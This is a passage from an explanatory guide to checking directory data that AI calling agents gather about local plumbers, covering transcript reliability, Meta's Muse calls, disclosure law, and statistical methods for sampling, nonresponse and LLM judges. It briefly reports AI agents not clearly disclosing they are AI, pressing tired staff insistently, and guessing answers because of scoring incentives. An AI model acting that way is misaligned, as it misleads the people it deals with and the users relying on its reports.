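If the agent provides only a summary, the user can't tell whether the plumber said "sixty" or "sixty on weekdays, if you're in town". A transcript would show the conditions and whether the agent asked a leading question. But software produces the transcript too, and if it transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", both the transcript and the summary will give the wrong fee, and only a recording would show the mistake.

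The letting agent wouldn't need to hear all 40 recordings. He could listen to eight chosen at random, which would take 24 minutes at three minutes each. If the service doesn't share its recordings, as Google apparently doesn't, he can phone a few of the plumbers instead. That is a weaker check on the AI agent, because a plumber's quote can differ between calls.

Tests at Meta showed how much a summary of a phone call can leave out. On September 22, Koebler (2026) reported in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* that call-centre workers were making some of Muse's calls. Financial Express' *Why are Meta employees concerned about Muse's phone calls?* relays the details of a similar Reuters story published the same day. One Meta employee had asked Muse to negotiate his internet bill. The transcript showed that the caller was a human contractor who made a racist reference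 during the call. A summary would probably have omitted this.

Some testers didn't know beforehand that a person would make their call, according to Digital Trends. A Meta vice president told staff that the company had "rolled back" the human callers for now, but Infobae notes that Meta's November announcement didn't clarify whether people still make some of the calls. This hardly matters when a user only wants a plumber's call-out fee, and a human caller may well get a better answer. It matters more when a user gives Muse private details believing that no person will see them.

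The same vice president wrote that human callers had raised the success rate to between 95 and 98 per cent in some tests. That is higher than the rate for AI calls, which the article doesn't give. These are internal figures, and "success" presumably means that the caller completed the errand, so a call that yielded the wrong price could still count.

No independent accuracy test of any of these services has turned up in the companies' pages or in coverage of the launches. Lilly wrote about Call for Me without trying it, and other articles rely on demonstrations or users who were pleased with a call. A useful test would have someone listen to a few hundred call recordings and compare what the business said with what the agent reported to the user.

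### Businesses that hang up, and software that answers

An agent gets no answer if the business won't talk to it. One Meta employee tried to have Muse call his insurer and complained that "they keep hanging up on Muse when they hear it is AI", Financial Express reports. In Seattle, a karaoke bar worker asked whether the caller was an AI and then demanded a real person, according to Infobae.

If the plumber hangs up, the call provides no support for any fee the agent reports. Fisher writes that Google may list firms that hang up under a heading like "Businesses we couldn't reach". That heading is fair if the user understands that the AI couldn't reach them but a person might. He also claims that firms that answer badly will become less visible in search, but he offers no evidence, and his agency sells help with that problem.

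Hang-ups also skew the results. Busy one-man firms may be the quickest to hang up on a machine, while chains with a call centre or an AI receptionist are more likely to answer. If the larger firms charge more, the average fee in the table will be too high. An agent that hides what it is would get more answers, as Rachel did, but it would have to mislead the people it depends on.

An agent's persistence can also be a problem. Newmoney's *Η νέα πραγματικότητα στην εξυπηρέτηση πελατών*, a Greek account of a Business Insider article, describes a claims worker at a Californian insurer who gets several calls per shift from one law firm's AI agent. When she can't answer a question, it becomes more insistent and stays on the line. A tired receptionist might guess just to end such a call, and the guess would look like any other answer in the table.

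AI callers still make only a small share of calls to customer-service lines, according to Newmoney, but their number is rising quickly. A call that once took the user six minutes now takes almost no effort, but a plumber still has to stop work to answer it. If 20 people a day had agents ask him the same six questions, at three minutes a call, he would lose an hour of work, and most of those people would hire someone else.

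Some owners are already annoyed by AI agents. The Insider's *Британские рестораны возвращаются к бронированию по телефону из-за ИИ-агентов*, a Russian summary of an article in The Guardian, reports that British restaurants are taking more bookings by phone because AI agents were grabbing tables online. Dave Strauss, co-owner of the London restaurant Bouchon Racine, answers the phone himself every day from 11 o'clock. When one caller admitted it was an AI, he told it never to ring again.

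Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Call, Text or WhatsApp To Confirm Business Details* (2026) reproduces a March notice in which Google told business owners that it may use its own automated calls and messages to check their profiles. Answering Google is a better use of the plumber's time than answering each customer, because one answer can serve everyone who looks at his profile. Google says it limits repeated calls for the same information and avoids calling late at night or early in the morning.

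Some firms no longer answer such calls in person. The receptionist at Dream Team gave its name as Erin and later said it was a "virtual assistant", so the conversation about the burst pipe was between two AI systems. That call went smoothly, but when Rachel called a pub in Lisburn, a hotel chain's automated phone system answered. The two systems failed to communicate, and the call ended without a price.

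When an AI receptionist answers, it is less clear whether the caller has reached the primary source. The receptionist speaks for the firm, and a customer could reasonably hold the firm to the $69 it quoted. But its answers may come only from what the owner typed into its settings. If he raised his fee in March and forgot to update the software, it will still quote the old fee in October, with no sign that the fee is out of date. A caller can reduce this risk by asking when the fee last changed, or by asking for a person.

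A wrong answer can also spread. *Google Business Profile*, a help page from the AI receptionist company Slang AI, advises customers to turn off Google's automated calls because Google may post inaccurate details to a customer's profile if the receptionist answers one. The warning is credible because Slang AI has no commercial reason to exaggerate a fault in its own product. Directories may then copy the error from the profile.

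### Disclosure, consent and opt-outs

In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, the main American law on automated calls. Callers generally need a person's prior consent to use an artificial voice in a call to their mobile phone, and many plumbers use a mobile as their business line. It is less clear whether a plumber consents to such calls by publishing his number.

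Marlar and Leon warn that US law may prohibit pollsters from combining an autodialler with an AI interviewer, or from having the AI ask for consent. If it does, Gallup would have to call people who had already agreed, or have a human start each call. A researcher who wants an AI to phone every plumber in a state faces similar legal questions, and Google's practice may not settle them.

From August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires AI systems that deal directly with people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. The Guinndex calls took place more than four months earlier. Anyone repeating them in Ireland should have the agent say at the start that it is an AI, and expect more people to hang up.

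Companies differ in how they identify their automated callers. Google's automated calls to businesses come from designated numbers and open by naming Google. Gemini introduces itself as an AI assistant calling for a named person. In the Volvo call that Schlicht shared, Muse said it was calling on his behalf and transcribing the conversation, but Engadget points out that it never explicitly called itself an AI. Meta had promised "proper disclosures" before the public launch, and its November announcement didn't specify how it would inform businesses.

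A business can opt out of Google's calls by telling the caller to stop or by changing a setting in its Business Profile. Google doesn't offer the calls for customers in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana or Nebraska. Search Engine Journal found no statement on whether the setting or the five-state exclusion covers Ask Maps.

These opt-outs apply only to Google. A plumber who wants no AI calls would have to refuse each company separately, and some may give him no way to do so. Call for Me uses the customer's own number, so blocking it would also block the customer. A plumber who has opted out will be missing from the letting agent's AI call results for a reason unrelated to his fee, hours or licence, and the letting agent can fill in that row only by ringing him personally.

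## Judging a whole report from a few checked claims

The letting agent has about an hour for phone calls, which is enough for ten of the 40 plumbers. He can use the results to estimate how many of the other rows in the table contain an error, as long as he picks the ten at random.

### Which plumbers to call

He numbers the rows from 1 to 40 and picks ten with a random-number generator. Ringing the first ten would be riskier, because an AI agent may well list the best-known firms first, and their details are the easiest to find.

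Drawing whole businesses instead of single claims makes sense because one call can settle most of a row. Ten plumbers cover 60 claims. If he drew 60 of the 240 claims at random, they would belong to about 33 plumbers, and he would have to ring them all. The drawback is that a row with one error tends to have others. If a plumber has retired, the listed phone number is probably dead and the hours false. If every row were either entirely right or entirely wrong, he would learn no more from checking all 60 claims about ten plumbers than from checking one claim about each.

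Many people would rather check the rows that look wrong. This is a good way to find errors, but it gives no overall rate. Suppose eight rows look suspicious, and the letting agent calls all eight and finds errors in four. He still knows nothing about the other 32, so the table could have anywhere from 4 to 36 wrong rows. To narrow this down, he also needs a random sample of the 32. If he calls eight of them and finds one with an error, he can estimate the total:

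4 + 32 × 1/8 = 8 wrong rows, or 20 per cent

Pooling all 16 calls would give 5 ÷ 16, or 31 per cent. That is too high, because suspicious rows make up half of his calls but only a fifth of the table.

According to TechTarget, American states must run surveys of this kind from July 10, 2028, using secret shoppers to check the directories of private Medicaid plans. The rule requires a random, representative sample that includes every area of the state a plan covers (Machledt and Yiu, 2025).

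A plumber picked at random has to stay in the sample even if his number doesn't work. *Inaccurate Medicaid Managed Care Network Lists May Compromise State Oversight*, an audit by the US health department's inspector general, examined lists of maternal health providers in five states. Insurers had supplied no accurate phone number for over a quarter of the providers. An auditor who moved on to the next name whenever a number failed would leave these providers out and make the lists look much more accurate than they are.

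### Ten calls without an error

Suppose the letting agent checks ten random rows and every claim in them is right. He may still have been lucky. If 9 of the 40 rows had an error, the chance that ten random calls would miss all nine is:

31/40 × 30/39 × … × 22/31 ≈ 5.2 per cent

With ten wrong rows, the chance of a clean sample falls to 3.5 per cent. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, he rules out any number of wrong rows that would give a clean sample less than 5 per cent of the time. This rules out ten but not nine, so up to 9 of the 40 rows (22.5 per cent) may still contain an error.

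This calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without repeats from a fixed list. A common shortcut, the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of checks. For ten clean checks, it gives 30 per cent, or 12 rows.

| Plumbers called, with no error found | Rows that may still have an error | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | up to 17 | 24 |
| 10 | up to 9 | 12 |
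| 20 | up to 4 | 6 |
| 30 | up to 2 | 4 |
| 40 | 0 | 3 |

The rule of three is meant for more than about 30 checks, and it assumes the table has an unlimited number of rows. So even if the letting agent had checked all 40 rows and found no errors, the rule would still allow for three wrong ones.

The shortcut is riskier when applied to claims. Sixty correct claims would give 3 ÷ 60, or 5 per cent, which is 12 wrong claims out of 240. That figure is valid only if errors are scattered independently across the table. If nine rows contain errors, each could have between one and six, so the total could be anywhere from 9 to 54.

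A longer table hardly changes the result. If he checks ten random rows out of 400 and finds no errors, up to 102 rows (25.5 per cent) may still have one, compared with 22.5 per cent for the table of 40. His confidence depends much more on how many plumbers he calls than on what share of the table they make up.

If one of the ten checked rows has an error, the maximum number of rows that may be wrong in the table of 40 rises from 9 to 14. *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes* (Bartroff, Lorden and Wang, 2021) describes a method, with software, for calculating exact confidence intervals that are as narrow as possible on average.

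All these limits assume that the letting agent chose the number of calls beforehand. If he keeps calling until the result looks good, he will be too confident in it. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) gives limits for people who check one item at a time and look at the result after each one.

### When plumbers don't answer

Now suppose he calls 15 plumbers chosen at random. Five never answer. Of the ten who do, two have a wrong claim in their rows.

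Dividing 2 by 10 gives an error rate of 20 per cent, but this assumes that the rows for the five plumbers who didn't answer have errors as often as the rows for the ten who did. Manski (2016), in *Credible interval estimates for official statistics with survey nonresponse*, notes that government agencies usually make an assumption like this, after adjusting for what they know about the people who didn't respond. The assumption is doubtful for plumbers because retired ones don't answer, although busy ones whose rows are accurate don't answer either.

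Without the assumption, the letting agent can only say that between none and all of the five rows have an error. For the 15 plumbers in the sample, this gives:

Lowest possible rate: 2 ÷ 15 = 13 per cent

Highest possible rate: (2 + 5) ÷ 15 = 47 per cent

The gap between the two equals the share of plumbers who didn't answer, 5 out of 15. Calling more plumbers won't narrow it if a third still don't answer.

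*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) shows how much nonresponse can add to the margin of error in an election poll. In the summer of 2024, the New York Times and Siena College tried to reach more than 113,000 voters and got 1,532 responses. They reported a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points, which covers only the error from random sampling. If we knew nothing about the views of the people who didn't respond, Dominitz and Manski's formula would give a total margin of about 49 points.

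They recommend the midpoint of the range as the best single figure, which here is 30 per cent. For these 15 plumbers, it can be wrong by at most 17 points, while 20 per cent could be wrong by as much as 27.

The range for all 40 plumbers is even wider, because the 15 may not be typical. If 27 of the 40 rows were wrong, a random sample of 15 would include seven or fewer wrong ones about 3.4 per cent of the time. If 28 were wrong, that falls to 1.7 per cent. Allowing a 2.5 per cent risk at each end, the letting agent can conclude only that between 2 and 27 rows are wrong, which is too wide a range to be much use.

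*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) recounts that the statistician Cochran used such worst-case ranges for surveys with missing data in 1953 but gave them up because they were often very conservative. As a compromise, *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding assumptions and reporting how much each one narrows the range.

Knowing why an answer is missing can help. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016), a study of HIV in Malawi, treats some reasons for a missing result, such as moving away, as unrelated to whether the person had HIV, which narrows the range for everyone else. The letting agent could make the same assumption if, say, the phone network was down all week in the street where two of the five plumbers work.

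| What he knows or assumes about the five | Error rate in the sample |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 to 47% |
| Two didn't answer because of the network fault, which has nothing to do with their rows | 15 to 38% |
| The licensing board's register contradicts one of their licence claims | 20 to 47% |
| All five have errors as often as those who answered | 20% |

For the second row, he leaves the two plumbers out and calculates 2 ÷ 13 and 5 ÷ 13.

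He can also ring the five plumbers who didn't answer again. If two of them answer and their rows are right, the highest possible error rate falls from 47 to 33 per cent. That narrows the estimate more than calling two new plumbers, who may not answer either.

### Correcting an automated judge

An automated judge, a language model that marks each claim as right or wrong, can go through all 240 claims at little cost, but it makes mistakes. The calls are too few to give a precise error rate on their own. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to combine the two. It starts with the share of claims in the whole table that the judge marked wrong, then corrects that share by how far off the judge's share was on the claims somebody has checked.

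Suppose the judge flags 15 per cent of all claims as wrong. It also flags 15 per cent of the claims about the plumbers the letting agent called, but 20 per cent of those turned out to be wrong. The judge's rate is 5 points too low on the called claims, so the method adds 5 points to its rate for the table:

15 + (20 − 15) = 20 per cent

Here the calls alone would give the same answer, because the judge flags the same share of claims in the sample as in the table. If the judge had flagged only 10 per cent of the claims checked by phone, the estimate would be 15 + (20 − 10) = 25 per cent, whereas the calls alone would still give 15 per cent. The method adds the 10 points because the letting agent would have happened to call plumbers whose rows looked better than average.

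The judge also makes the estimate more precise if it is good enough. Suppose the letting agent has checked 60 claims and found 12 wrong. The judge flagged nine of the 60, eight of them correctly, so it missed four errors and raised one false alarm. The 95 per cent interval extends this far on either side of the estimate:

1.96 × √(s² ÷ n + v ÷ N)

Here n is the number of claims checked by phone, and N is the number that only the judge has assessed. The variance of the judge's flags, v, is 0.15 × 0.85, or about 0.13. The variance of its mistakes, s², matters more. For yes-or-no judgements, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives s² as the share of misses plus the share of false alarms, minus the square of the difference between the flagged share and the true share.

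s² = 4/60 + 1/60 − 0.05² ≈ 0.081

If the judge and the plumbers stayed the same, the interval would depend on the number of claims as follows:

| Claims checked by phone | Claims in the table | Calls alone | Calls and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 240 | ± 10.1 points | ± 8.9 points |
| 60 | 2,400 | ± 10.1 points | ± 7.3 points |
| 240 | 2,400 | ± 5.1 points | ± 3.9 points |

Letting the judge read ten times as many claims narrows the interval a little, but calling four times as many plumbers halves or nearly halves it. A poor judge can widen the interval. If only three of its nine flags had been correct, the interval for the table of 240 would have been ± 13.6 points, wider than without the judge.

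*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) reduces this risk by giving the judge less weight when its predictions are poor. The weight is calculated from the checked claims, so it is unreliable when there are few of them. *Regression for the Mean* (Eyre and Madras, 2024) found that PPI++ could then do worse than using the checked claims alone.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends at least 30 checked items and does not report a corrected result for fewer than 15. The letting agent has 60 claims, but they come from only ten plumbers and their errors aren't independent, so the intervals in the table above are too narrow. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) deals with a similar mismatch, where people label single documents but the score is for a whole search query. Counting each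 plumber as one item is the safe choice for the table, but ten items are too few for this method.

The method needs no assumptions about how the judge works, but it does make others:

- The called plumbers are a random sample of the table. If a third of them don't answer, this no longer holds, and the judge can't repair it without further assumptions.
- Nobody adjusts the judge using the same calls. Arawjo compares even a quick look at the disagreements, followed by a change to the judge's instructions, to cheating. The judge would then look more accurate on those claims than on the rest.
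- The calls give the right answers. If a plumber's son quotes last year's fee, the method will treat it as the truth.

An AI judge that usually agrees with people still needs the correction. Arawjo shows this with student essays on four topics. The average score of six AI judges was in "substantial agreement" with human scores, but statistical tests found clear differences between topics in the AI scores and no significant difference in the human scores for all the essays.

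Perfect agreement on a small sample is also misleading, because the formula then treats the judge as perfect everywhere. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary items that the judge got wrong, one in each direction, and disclosing them.

Measuring the judge's mistakes once and reusing the correction for other towns would save calls, but it can give wrong results. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a test on biology questions in which sharing a correction between two AI models made the better one look worse, with high apparent confidence.

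The same could happen with plumbers. The judge in the example catches two thirds of wrong claims in the town, but it might catch only one third in a village with few web pages to compare. If 20 per cent of the village's claims were wrong, a correction based on the town's catch rate would give an estimate of about 10 per cent.

### Including businesses the user already knows

The letting agent has worked with some of the plumbers for years and knows of others that have closed. He can use these firms for a seeded check, in which he includes businesses he already knows about and compares the AI agent's answers with what he knows, without calling anyone. The best way is to give the AI agent a list of names to fill in, with the known firms mixed in and unmarked.

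Closed firms are especially useful test cases because outdated listings are common. If the agent describes four of five closed plumbers as still trading, it rarely detects closures. That 80 per cent error rate applies only to closed firms, not to the whole table. If only three of the 40 firms on the agent's list had closed, the same weakness would produce two or three wrong rows, or about 6 per cent.

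Familiar firms can mislead him in the other direction. Suppose the 40 plumbers include ten well-known firms, whose rows have an error 5 per cent of the time, and 30 obscure ones, whose rows have an error 30 per cent of the time. The table would contain nine or ten wrong rows, about 24 per cent. But the plumbers he knows are probably among the well-known ones, and five of those would all be right 77 per cent of the time:

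0.95^5 ≈ 77 per cent

A seeded check is better at revealing faults than at ruling them out. Estimating the overall fault rate still requires a random sample.

He can test an automated judge similarly, by changing one digit in each of ten phone numbers he knows are right. If the judge misses most of the changes, it is useless. Even if it catches them all, it may miss outdated numbers, because a number with a changed digit conflicts with every page on the web, while an outdated one may match several directories.

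If he rewrites his instructions until the agent gets the known plumbers right, those seeds no longer test whether the other rows have improved, and he needs new ones.

### Scoring an empty cell

An evaluator comparing two agents has to decide how to score a cell marked "not found". If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, an agent should guess whenever it can't find the answer, because the guess might be right.

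Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this kind of scoring encourages language models to make things up. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Web search doesn't remove the incentive, because a guess can still score points when the search finds nothing certain.

They propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. If that confidence target is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. An agent that has a probability p of being right can then expect this score from answering:

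p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The result is above zero only when p is greater than t, so the agent does best by answering when it is more confident than the target and leaving the cell empty otherwise. A target of 50 per cent gives a penalty of 1 point, 75 per cent gives 3, and 90 per cent gives 9. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for the 75 per cent target, but their formula gives 3.)

Suppose two agents try to find the call-out fees of all 40 plumbers. Agent A reports a fee for every plumber, with 28 right and 12 wrong. Agent B gets 23 right and one wrong, and marks the other 16 as "not found".

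| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong fee | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 28 | 23 |
| 50% | 1 | 16 | 22 |
| 75% | 3 | −8 | 20 |
| 90% | 9 | −80 | 14 |

Agent A wins only at targets below about 31 per cent, where the penalty for a wrong fee is less than about 0.45 points. At a target of 75 per cent, it does worse than an empty column, which scores zero. An evaluator should therefore report the number of filled cells beside the score, because otherwise an agent that answers almost nothing may look respectable.

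Kalai and colleagues say the ideal penalty would reflect the actual harm of an error, but that this is impractical for a general benchmark because the harm varies with the use. Someone with a particular table can roughly estimate that harm. If wrongly listing a business as licensed does 19 times as much harm as correctly listing one does good, the penalty should be 19, which corresponds to a target of 95 per cent. A target of 50 per cent might be enough for opening hours.

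The user can put the target in the request, for example: "Give a fee only if you are more than 90 per cent sure, and otherwise write 'not found'." To test whether the agent can follow it, the user could run the same job with targets of 50 and 90 per cent, then phone a random sample of plumbers to check the fees. The table from the 90 per cent run should have more empty cells and a smaller share of wrong fees among the filled ones. If it has more empty cells but no smaller a share of wrong fees, the agent can't tell which of its answers are doubtful.

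### Spending calls where errors cost most

A tenant who needs a new boiler may use the table to choose three plumbers and ask them for quotes. For him, an overall error rate is of little use. If 20 per cent of rows have an error and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of his three rows is wrong is:

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49 per cent

The rate doesn't show which one. He should check all three rows, which takes about 18 minutes, and ignore most of the other 37.

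He can start by checking the licences on the board's register, then call the plumbers about their fees, which will also test the phone numbers. If the table lists only a few suitable plumbers, he might also call one he rejected because of a high fee or a "no" under emergency service, since a false entry there could have led him to reject the best choice.

The letting agent who publishes the table for all his tenants has a different problem, because he doesn't know which rows they will use. He needs a random sample first, to decide whether the table is good enough to publish. Suppose he wants to be 95 per cent confident that no more than 10 per cent of the rows have an error. If every call finds a correct row, the number he needs is:

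| Plumbers in the directory | Random calls needed, with no error found | Time at six minutes each | Time to call them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 18 | 1.8 hours | 4 hours |
| 400 | 27 | 2.7 hours | 40 hours |

With a list of 40 plumbers, calling a sample of 18 saves only about two hours, and a single error means making more calls, so the person checking may as well call all 40. With a list of 400, sampling saves most of a working week.

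If he has an automated judge, he can divide his calls between the claims it flagged and those it didn't. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that choosing how many true answers to collect for each kind of verdict can narrow the interval. He has to choose claims at random within each group and weight the results, as with the suspicious rows.

A checker who wants to fix errors should call businesses in a different order from one who wants to estimate how many errors there are. Suppose 100 tenants a year use one plumber's row, which has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, and two tenants use another, which has a 40 per cent chance. If neither is checked, the first would mislead five tenants a year on average and the second fewer than one. The checker should therefore call the first plumber before the second, even though the first row is more likely to be right.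 An error that could send an unlicensed plumber to someone's home should also count for more than one that wastes a phone call.

He should keep the two sets of calls separate in his records, because the popular rows aren't a random sample. Correcting the rows he called doesn't fix the others. If ten random calls find two wrong rows, he can expect about eight in the whole table of 40. After he corrects those two, about six remain among the 30 plumbers he hasn't called. He should put any note that he checked the details by phone beside the ten rows he called, not at the top of the directory.
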